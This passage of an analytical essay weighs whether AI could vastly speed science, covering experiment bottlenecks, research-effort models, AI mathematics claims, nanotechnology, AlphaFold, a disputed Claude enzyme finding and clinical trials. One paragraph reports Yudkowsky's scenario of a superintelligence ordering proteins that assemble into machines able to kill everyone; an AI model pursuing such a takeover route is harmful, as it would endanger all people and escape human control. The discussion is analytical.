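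A richer laboratory could instead run experiments before knowing whether it will need them, much as the Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant at once. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. To cover every possibility five rounds ahead, the laboratory has to run 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments at the same time. Doing this twice gets through all ten rounds in a year, but takes 62 experiments where ten would have been enough. Covering all ten rounds at once would take 1,023. Real experiments often have more than two possible results, including some that nobody thought of, so the number of experiments needed usually rises faster than this.

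The same example helps explain why Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. A hundredfold speed-up would mean fitting the five years of experiments into 18 days, which is shorter than most mouse pregnancies. He thinks some experiments need a minimum number of attempts, each of which takes a minimum time. He is still open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. Doing it in five years would be an even higher average rate, but a decade leaves time for several attempts, and any number of projects could run in parallel.

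### Whether AI would stay near the best humans

People who expect superintelligence object from the other direction. Amodei's AI starts out somewhat better than a Nobel Prize winner, and he forecasts the next five to ten years as if it would stay roughly that good. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay, repeats the definition unchanged. Yet such an AI would presumably also work on improving AI. Some evidence suggests this has begun. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

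He replies in another footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but expects this to matter less than people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns and other factors eventually limit progress. The formula supports him, at least on speed. If thinking takes half of a project's time, making it 10,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster raises the project's overall speed-up only from 1.98 to 2.00.

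But an AI that is smarter as well as faster might also shorten the slow part of the project, because it might need fewer experiments or notice that some old data already contained the answer. Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors" over time. His footnote is therefore convincing only if greater intelligence stops saving experiments beyond some point, and he doesn't say where that point would be. This objection to the footnote depends on premise 2, that better thinking can shorten or replace most experiments.

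### The case for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a forecast close to Amodei's by another route. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from total research effort and ask how much it would have to grow to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, which they call "fishing out", and researchers working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another, which they call "stepping on toes". Economists often write a model of this kind as

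growth rate of technology = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^−β

*R* is research effort and *A* is the current level of technology. The stepping-on-toes effect makes λ less than one, so doubling the effort less than doubles the growth rate. The fishing-out effect makes β greater than zero, so growth slows as technology advances unless effort keeps rising.

They calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, which is not far from the 2,000-fold that Bloom and colleagues' American figures imply. To allow for the limits that experiments and equipment impose, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, giving 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the size of training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after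 matching human effort. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase, a thousand times more than they require. (Their text once gives the lower end as ten billion, but their table has ten million, which is enough for the argument.) Without the allowance for experiments, they estimate that this scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

They also argue that AI researchers would have strengths that no number of people could match. Developers could train an AI solely for science, which the human brain did not evolve to do. One AI could be expert in many fields at once, or work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. If Amodei is right that many discoveries could be made by connecting facts from different fields, these strengths would matter a good deal.

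The weak point is multiplying the required effort by ten to allow for experiments, which assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of them. If a project like the ten-year one above still needs all ten rounds of experiments, thinking ten million times faster only doubles the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that better-chosen experiments would reduce the number of rounds, and that firms would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually robots to staff them. Economists disagree about how far one input can replace another in this way. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the thousandfold margin gives little protection.

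### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times faster, within thirty years of such machines existing. This forecast is compatible with a slow start, so people who are ill could still wait decades to benefit.

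The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and asked about a much shorter period. One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% thought this at least 50% likely. AI Impacts received 299 answers to the question, about a tenth of the sample. Researchers were thus fairly confident of a large speed-up eventually, but about evenly split on whether it would come within a few years.

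The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. The respondents' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 edition. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives 2098 as the 50% date for machines that could do every occupation. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

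The surveys are also weak evidence about medicine, because people who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how long a cell culture or a clinical trial takes. They should be more reliable about what AI can do by thinking alone, but the experts disagree there too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI had solved one of the problems.

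### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly everything

Mathematicians usually need no equipment beyond a computer, so *f* is close to one in mathematics. If abundant thinking speeds up any field, it should speed up this one.

OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to the company, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent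 about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the two are right, people supplied some of the thinking, and the rest was fast but expensive.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, mostly written by the unreleased model, containing 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to an algebra question that had been open since the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups equal about 9% of that number. The success rate may be higher, because the company published only results it considered significant.

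Several weeks later, much of this remained unchecked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), by late November OpenAI had translated the proofs of about 42% of the main results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The company had withdrawn three papers within about a day of publication because of a sign error, and had revised 14 others. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found it. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the results.

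Mathematicians gave mixed verdicts. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the papers to prove correct or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, to help correct for the selection of successes.

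It makes sense to wait for the checks because OpenAI researchers have made a mistaken claim of this kind before. In October 2025, they announced that an earlier model, GPT-5, had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The 2026 results are much better supported, because trusting a proof that passes Lean doesn't require trusting the company. If at least the results with a Lean version hold up, an AI has answered well over a hundred research questions with a few hours of computing for each, and premise 1 is largely right about mathematics.

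Even in mathematics, though, some of the work has not become faster. If a proof used to take three years to find and a year for other mathematicians to check, finding it instantly makes the whole process only four times faster. Lean removes much of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about, and people who want to build on a proof generally have to understand it. Biologists lack even this help, because no program can confirm that a drug works just by checking the reasoning behind the proposal.

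## Whether calculation can replace experiments

Premise 2 is that better thinking can shorten or replace most experiments. If an AI could predict the result of every experiment, the ten-year biology project in the earlier example would need no laboratory, and the AI could finish it within weeks. It might calculate the results from the laws of physics, as astronomers calculate the date of an eclipse, or find them in data that others have already collected. If neither method were good enough, it could have robots run thousands of experiments at once. That would make experiments cheaper, but the AI would still have to wait for the results.

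### Drexler's molecular machines

The most debated example is molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in a 1981 paper and made famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists normally make a molecule by mixing ingredients that collide at random. Drexler imagined machines smaller than a cell that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called mechanosynthesis. His main evidence that something like this is possible was that ribosomes in living cells build proteins one piece at a time. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated how gears, bearings and robot arms made of diamond-like carbon might work at that scale.

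Advocates have since imagined treatments that send billions of such machines into the body, and small factories that make almost anything from cheap chemicals. If an AI could design these in a few weeks, disease and poverty would look much easier to solve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that a superintelligence could design such machines largely by reasoning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described an AI that orders proteins that assemble into simple machines, which then build better ones. He meant this as a minimum estimate of how such an AI could kill everyone, but the same skill would presumably be useful in medicine. He has long argued that scientists learn far less from their observations than they could. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as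 a hypothesis by the third frame.

Thinking of a hypothesis is not enough to know that it is true. For a falling apple, the predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Astronomers had to observe the orbit of Mercury and starlight passing the sun to tell the theories apart. No amount of thinking can reveal some facts, such as how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind his back.

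Nanotechnology supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the apple example does, because it probably needs no new physics. Physicists have known the equations that govern atoms and electrons since the 1920s. Paul Dirac, who helped find them, wrote in 1929 that they covered all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that they were too complicated to solve.

### What it costs to solve the equations

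They are complicated because electrons repel one another, so a chemist can't calculate the path of each one separately. An exact calculation has to give a weight to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Suppose a molecule has *n* electrons, half of each spin, and the calculation allows them *M* orbitals, or places to be. The number of arrangements is then the square of the number of ways to choose *n*/2 orbitals out of *M*. It grows as follows:

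| Electrons | Orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 240 million |
| 20 | 40 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40 | 80 | 10³⁷ |

Doubling the size of a molecule roughly squares the number of electron arrangements that an exact calculation must cover. Each extra electron makes the calculation about nine times larger, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about three more electrons. One of the largest exact calculations so far, published in 2024, covered about 1.3 trillion arrangements for propane, which has 11 atoms. Even that calculation used a simplified set of orbitals. A diamond tool tip of a hundred carbon atoms would have 600 electrons.

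Chemists therefore use approximations, most commonly density functional theory, which works with the average density of the electrons instead of all their arrangements. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. But one term in the theory, which covers the subtler effects of electrons on one another, has no known exact formula that a computer could use. The usual estimates miss much of the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, unless chemists add a correction. This force matters a good deal for tiny parts that slide past one another.

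Small errors also have large effects, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in that energy, which is common for these methods, changes the predicted speed about fifty-fold. A tool designed using such a prediction might release its atom too early or never release it.

An AI could improve on today's approximations. In 2025 Microsoft Research reported that Skala, a machine-learned version of density functional theory, predicted some energies of small molecules about as accurately as good experiments measure them. Other researchers have trained models of the forces between atoms on crystals alone and found that the models also worked well for liquids and gases. Quantum computers might one day avoid the exponential growth in computation for many molecules, although building these computers also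 takes many experiments. Drexler answered that engineers can leave a margin for error. A designer of molecular machines could choose stiff parts for which a rough calculation is enough, just as a bridge builder doesn't calculate the position of every atom in the steel.

AI has also become very good at deduction when it has complete rules to work from. According to *AI #196*, a late November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A more relevant example comes from theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, Von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from this field, his former one, that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that looked too laborious to attempt. Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding corrections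 called loops, each much harder than the last, and Claude reached the ninth about a month after he issued the challenge.

However, that calculation used N=4 super-Yang–Mills, a simplified theory that doesn't describe real particles, so nobody had to check the answer against a real collision. A designer of molecular machines has to know whether an approximation holds for the actual surface they are working with. If the approximation has never been tested on anything similar, more reasoning may not tell them.

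### titotal's investigation

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compared Yudkowsky's scenario with the laboratory record. titotal is the pseudonym of a physicist who simulates materials at this scale for a living, though he is not a specialist in mechanosynthesis. He took advice from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, one of the few people who had tried to do it.

Few experiments have built anything by positioning individual atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM used a microscope tip to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003 a group in Osaka removed a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle simulated a set of tools for building diamond, and in 2008 Moriarty won a grant to test reactions of that kind. His group found diamond surfaces very hard to prepare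 and image clearly, and its successes were with silicon instead. Nobody has publicly shown even a small diamond part built this way.

Better simulation would have solved only some of the problems. For example, the result of pressing a tip against a surface depends on the arrangement of the last few atoms on the tip. Experimenters often don't know this arrangement, and it can change when the tip touches something. Silicon and gold surfaces also rearrange in ways that calculations that use little compute can miss. An AI would need measurements to know which surface and which tip it had.

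titotal does not claim that the technology is impossible. He thinks it might turn out to be impossible, impractical or merely disappointing, and that developing it would take a long time even with AGI. Other sceptics object to particular designs. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues, for instance, that a self-copying machine made largely of a rare element would run short of it outside controlled conditions, much as algae often run short of iron.

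The best reply to titotal is that slow progress by a handful of people is poor evidence about what a million superintelligences could do. Moriarty's grant was less than £2 million, and mechanosynthesis has never received funding close to that for computer chips. In 1600 an engineer could have given good reasons why nobody would ever build a flying machine, but those reasons stopped applying once people became much better at research. An AI might also start with proteins instead of diamond, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, since cells already make proteins.

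This reply makes it plausible that an AI could eventually invent some form of nanotechnology, but it does little to show that the AI could do so quickly. An engineer in 1600 who said that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right, although such machines were possible. No existing laboratory can test thousands of diamond reactions at once, and building one might well take more than a year. Optimists sometimes imagine ten thousand brilliant scientists with a billion years to think and no laboratory. Those scientists might produce an excellent list of designs, but they would still not know which ones worked.

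Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought the molecular assemblers proposed by Eric Drexler could not work. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to release it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and they argued in print until 2003 without agreeing. Both were experts reasoning from the same physics, so their failure to agree suggests that reasoning alone was not enough to settle the question.

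### AlphaFold and the use of old data

AlphaFold is the best example of calculation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In a 2020 contest, the organisers gave competitors the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions were typically right to within about the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins.

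Proteins often have thousands of atoms, so nobody could predict their shapes by solving the exact equations. AlphaFold relies on patterns instead. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that biologists have been filling since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data collected over decades. A common estimate is that one laboratory structure costs about $100,000, so the training data would have cost around $17 billion to produce.

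AlphaFold shows that calculation can give useful answers even when exact ones are out of reach. But it was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over fifty years, and nanotechnology has no comparable archive of working machine parts. An AI could commission experiments to create one. This would probably take less than fifty years, because biologists spent much of that time inventing the methods, but it would take longer than calculation alone.

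AlphaFold also leaves most questions in biology unanswered. It mainly predicts a single shape for each protein, though many proteins move between several, and it is less reliable for flexible regions. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data and found that even some of the highest-confidence predictions were wrong in important details. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Even when the predicted shape is correct, a doctor can't tell from it whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

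### The enzyme system that Claude found

The most disputed recent case also depends on old data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced the company's new biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a database for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes the search, which covered 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

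About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, then narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and finally to 20 worth close study. One copy read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, and noticed the same short sequence recurring at regular intervals. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech account, reports that the instructions had not mentioned repeats. An ordinary search program would probably have missed the repeats, because it sorts sequences by features someone chose in advance.

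The team named the system ART. Part of the follow-up also used published measurements from one such virus, which showed that, fifteen minutes after infection, short RNAs from the repeated region made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. So the cell makes a lot of RNA from this region, but nobody knows what the region is for.

The team also has not shown that the enzyme is active. Anthropic compares ART to CRISPR, but ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Claude's apparent contribution was to notice the repeats and a partner gene.

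Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his group had identified and characterised the same sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons". The group had not published the work, but Claude had access to his draft thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

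Mestre has no proof that Anthropic used his data. He told Scripps News he thinks it's more likely that people at Anthropic knew more beforehand and guided the search more closely than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

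If Claude had seen the Copenhagen work, the case is poor evidence that AI can discover things in old data. If it had not, it did in a day what Anthropic estimates would take an expert weeks or months. Comparing Claude's 21 hours with the Copenhagen group's four years would be misleading, because the group spent part of that time characterising the system, which Anthropic's scientists had barely begun to do. Noticing the CRISPR repeats was only the start of 25 years' work, and noticing is the step Claude may have shortened. Human scientists still carry out all the experiments, and they now have to find out what the system does.

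### Laboratories run by AI

An AI that has to experiment could do so on a large scale. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a solution of cell parts, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40%.

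The project avoided much of the waiting in ordinary biology by running an average of 6,000 tests in each round. It still needed multiple rounds because GPT-5 could not work out the best recipe in advance. The task also suited robots unusually well, because every test used the same few liquid-handling steps and the protein glows, so a machine could measure how much was made. People still had to prepare ingredients and sort out practical problems. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told Scripps News that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

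Testing many designs at once becomes harder as the designs get larger. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that attack only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, concludes that building and testing such viruses is now the main difficulty in turning them into treatments, because the number of designs to screen rises much faster than the cost of computing them.

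The designs started from a natural virus with 11 genes. As a rough estimate, if a design works only when every gene works, and each gene has the same independent chance of working, a success rate of 16 in 300 implies a chance of about 77% per gene. At that rate, a design with 50 genes would succeed about once in 600,000 attempts. If better models raised the chance per gene to 99%, about three in five of the larger designs would work. Imperfect prediction can therefore save an enormous number of experiments, provided that it is already very accurate.

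Experiments that run on a computer need neither robots nor chemicals, so they can test whether cheap experiments are enough. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 35 laboratories let 936 AI agents do research for twelve weeks, mostly on small language models. People chose the topics and paid for the computers, but were not supposed to write or correct code. The agents produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code themselves, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. But they had few new ideas. This suggests that current AI can lack good ideas even when experiments are nearly free, which supports premise 1 more than premise 2. A transformative AI would by assumption do better.

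Until robots improve, an AI working in biology also depends on people to do the physical lab work. Hong and colleagues tested how far advice can make up for inexperience, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of basic laboratory tasks over several weeks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

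With only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent experimenters within weeks. Both groups could look up what to do, so missing information was probably not their main obstacle. A project that employed trained technicians would not have the beginners' difficulties, but it would have to find enough technicians. Nobody has published a similar trial with the much more capable models of 2026.

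## Drug development as a test case

After the laboratory work, a promising medicine has to be tested in patients. An AI that could do without most of the laboratory work might still have to wait years for clinical trials, so premise 2 has to hold for trials too. Disease is also the problem that AI companies most often promise to solve, and drug companies and regulators keep good records of how long each step takes and how often it fails.

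### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive the disease. They look for a compound that blocks or activates it, make and test many variants, and choose one as their candidate. They then test the candidate in animals to see whether it is toxic. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

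| Stage | Usual length | Share that succeed | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | No reliable figure | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | No reliable figure | Laboratory work, waiting for biology |
| Phase 1 | Several months | About 50% | Waiting for biology |
| Phase 2 | Up to 2 years | 29% | Recruiting patients, waiting for biology |
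| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 58% | Recruiting patients, waiting for biology |
| Review | About 1 year | About 90% | Regulation |

Multiplying the four percentages gives a drug entering human trials about an 8% chance of reaching the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* are higher for phase 1 (70%) and lower for phase 3 (25 to 30%), but they give a similar overall chance.

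OpenAI puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years and the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Companies also spend months between phases analysing results, raising money and signing up hospitals. Much cheaper research tools have not shortened clinical trials. DNA sequencing has improved a billion-fold, yet the average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

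ProMarket, an economics publication, puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion and attributes most of it to trials and the failures within them, but work before human trials also accounts for a large share. The Tufts University economists who produced the best-known estimate of this size assigned about $1.1 billion of it to that earlier work. They estimated that taking one drug through phase 1 costs a company about $25 million, phase 2 about $59 million and phase 3 about $255 million. Other methods give very different totals. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $670.8 million and 10.8 years for the three phases, with less than a 5% chance of passing all three.

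### Whether better drugs would have faster trials

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks much of the delay happens because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to show that it does more good than harm. A drug with a large effect would need fewer trial patients and get approval more easily, and he estimates it would take about a year from start to finish. Many drugs could go through trials at the same time, and he expects each disease to need only "a few tries", so he thinks all this could fit into five to ten years.

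The statistics support him on the number of patients a trial needs, which falls with the square of the drug's effect. Suppose that 40% of people with some disease die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 36%, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups. If the drug lowers it to 4%, they need only about 20 in each group. With about 75 in each group, they could have the answer in three months instead of a year.

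Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however well the drug works. Dying patients might reasonably accept that risk, but healthy people who would take the drug for decades probably shouldn't.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for easier trials, objects that a drug that is likely to succeed can still need a slow trial. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Tests in rats without ovaries predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in women, and 83.7% of the drugs that reach phase 3 succeed there. Yet companies have only two candidates in late-stage trials. A phase 3 trial has to run until enough patients break bones, so it typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants,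 takes three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

This is a good answer to the claim that trials are slow because drugs fail, but a weaker one to Amodei. His argument depends on the size of the effect, and a drug can succeed reliably and still help only a little. But the osteoporosis drug denosumab, which the FDA approved in 2010, is a problem for his argument. It reduced spinal fractures by 68%, yet its main trial still followed about 7,900 women for three years. Hip fractures are more dangerous, and only 1.2% of the women on the placebo had one, so a small trial could not have shown whether the drug prevented them.

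### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of what is possible. These carry genetic instructions that make a person's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in the second week of January 2020, and the American company Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design by 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, nine months after the first dose. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

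The design took days because researchers had already solved the harder problems. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter mRNA so that the body would not attack it. Other groups spent decades developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells. By 2017, researchers working on a related virus had learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Some of this history supports Amodei's argument. He points out that Karikó's work went without support for years, and an AI might have recognized its value much sooner.

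The trials were fast partly because they were large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in their trial, and within four months 170 of them had caught COVID-19, including 162 who had received the placebo. With a tenth as many volunteers, the companies would have waited much longer for the same evidence. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators read the results as they arrived. The virus was also spreading fast and made people ill within days. None of this would help much with HIV. Researchers have been testing vaccines against it since 1987 without success.

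Amodei argues that the vaccines should have been available even sooner, after about two months. By mid-May 2020, two months after its first dose, Moderna had announced the most important antibody results for only eight volunteers, and nobody knew what level of antibodies would protect a person. Early results can also mislead. Those for CureVac's mRNA vaccine were promising, but in 2021 a trial of about 40,000 people found it only 48% effective. Researchers could have had an answer sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but they could have done this safely only with young, healthy people, who were not the ones most in need of protection.

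Even the full trials did not reveal that the mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors discovered this only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The benefits still greatly outweighed the risk for most people.

### Alzheimer's disease and ageing

It takes much longer to find out whether a treatment for Alzheimer's disease has worked. Lecanemab, which won full US approval in 2023, removes clumps of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its phase 3 trial followed 1,795 people for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, patients on the placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21. Amodei complains about drugs with small effects like this one. If lecanemab had stopped the decline, the difference would have been nearly four times as large, and about 130 patients would have been enough to detect it. A treatment that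 strong could get through its trials fairly quickly.

Prevention would take longer. Amyloid starts to build up 15 to 20 years before a patient has symptoms, and Amodei himself thinks existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. A trial that began in 2014 gave another drug, solanezumab, to people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and followed each of them for four and a half years. The results, which did not come out until 2023, showed that the drug had not slowed their decline.

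Researchers could shorten such trials with a surrogate marker, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. A good marker can save years. For example, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts how ill they will become, and in 1996 the FDA took only 42 days to review the HIV drug indinavir. But patients can die when doctors rely on a bad marker. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

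Amyloid has been a disappointing marker of whether Alzheimer's drugs help patients. Verubecestat greatly reduced the brain's production of amyloid, but patients did not improve, and in one trial their thinking got slightly worse. In 2021 the FDA went against the advice of its outside experts and approved aducanumab because the drug cleared amyloid. Its maker abandoned it less than three years later.

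An AI might find better markers by searching old trial data, but someone would still have to check them against what later happened to patients. The difficulty is also only partly scientific. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a marker for osteoporosis trials, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. Companies also prefer diseases for which trials give quick answers. According to research she cites, each year saved in bringing a treatment to market raises investment in research by 7 to 23%.

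She considers ageing the extreme case, because a trial might have to follow many people for decades. This may be too pessimistic about drugs that work when taken in old age. If 1.5% of participants die each year, which is typical of people in their late sixties, a trial of roughly 9,000 people could detect a 20% reduction in deaths within five years. But a trial of a drug that people had to start taking at 40 would need decades.

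Amodei thinks AI-driven medicine could double the human lifespan, and guesses that the most important requirement is a marker of ageing that stays reliable when researchers try to improve its readings. Companies already use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. Insilico Medicine (2026) says its experimental lung drug, rentosertib, lowered patients' biological age on six such clocks. Nobody has yet shown that people live longer when a drug lowers the reading on a clock.

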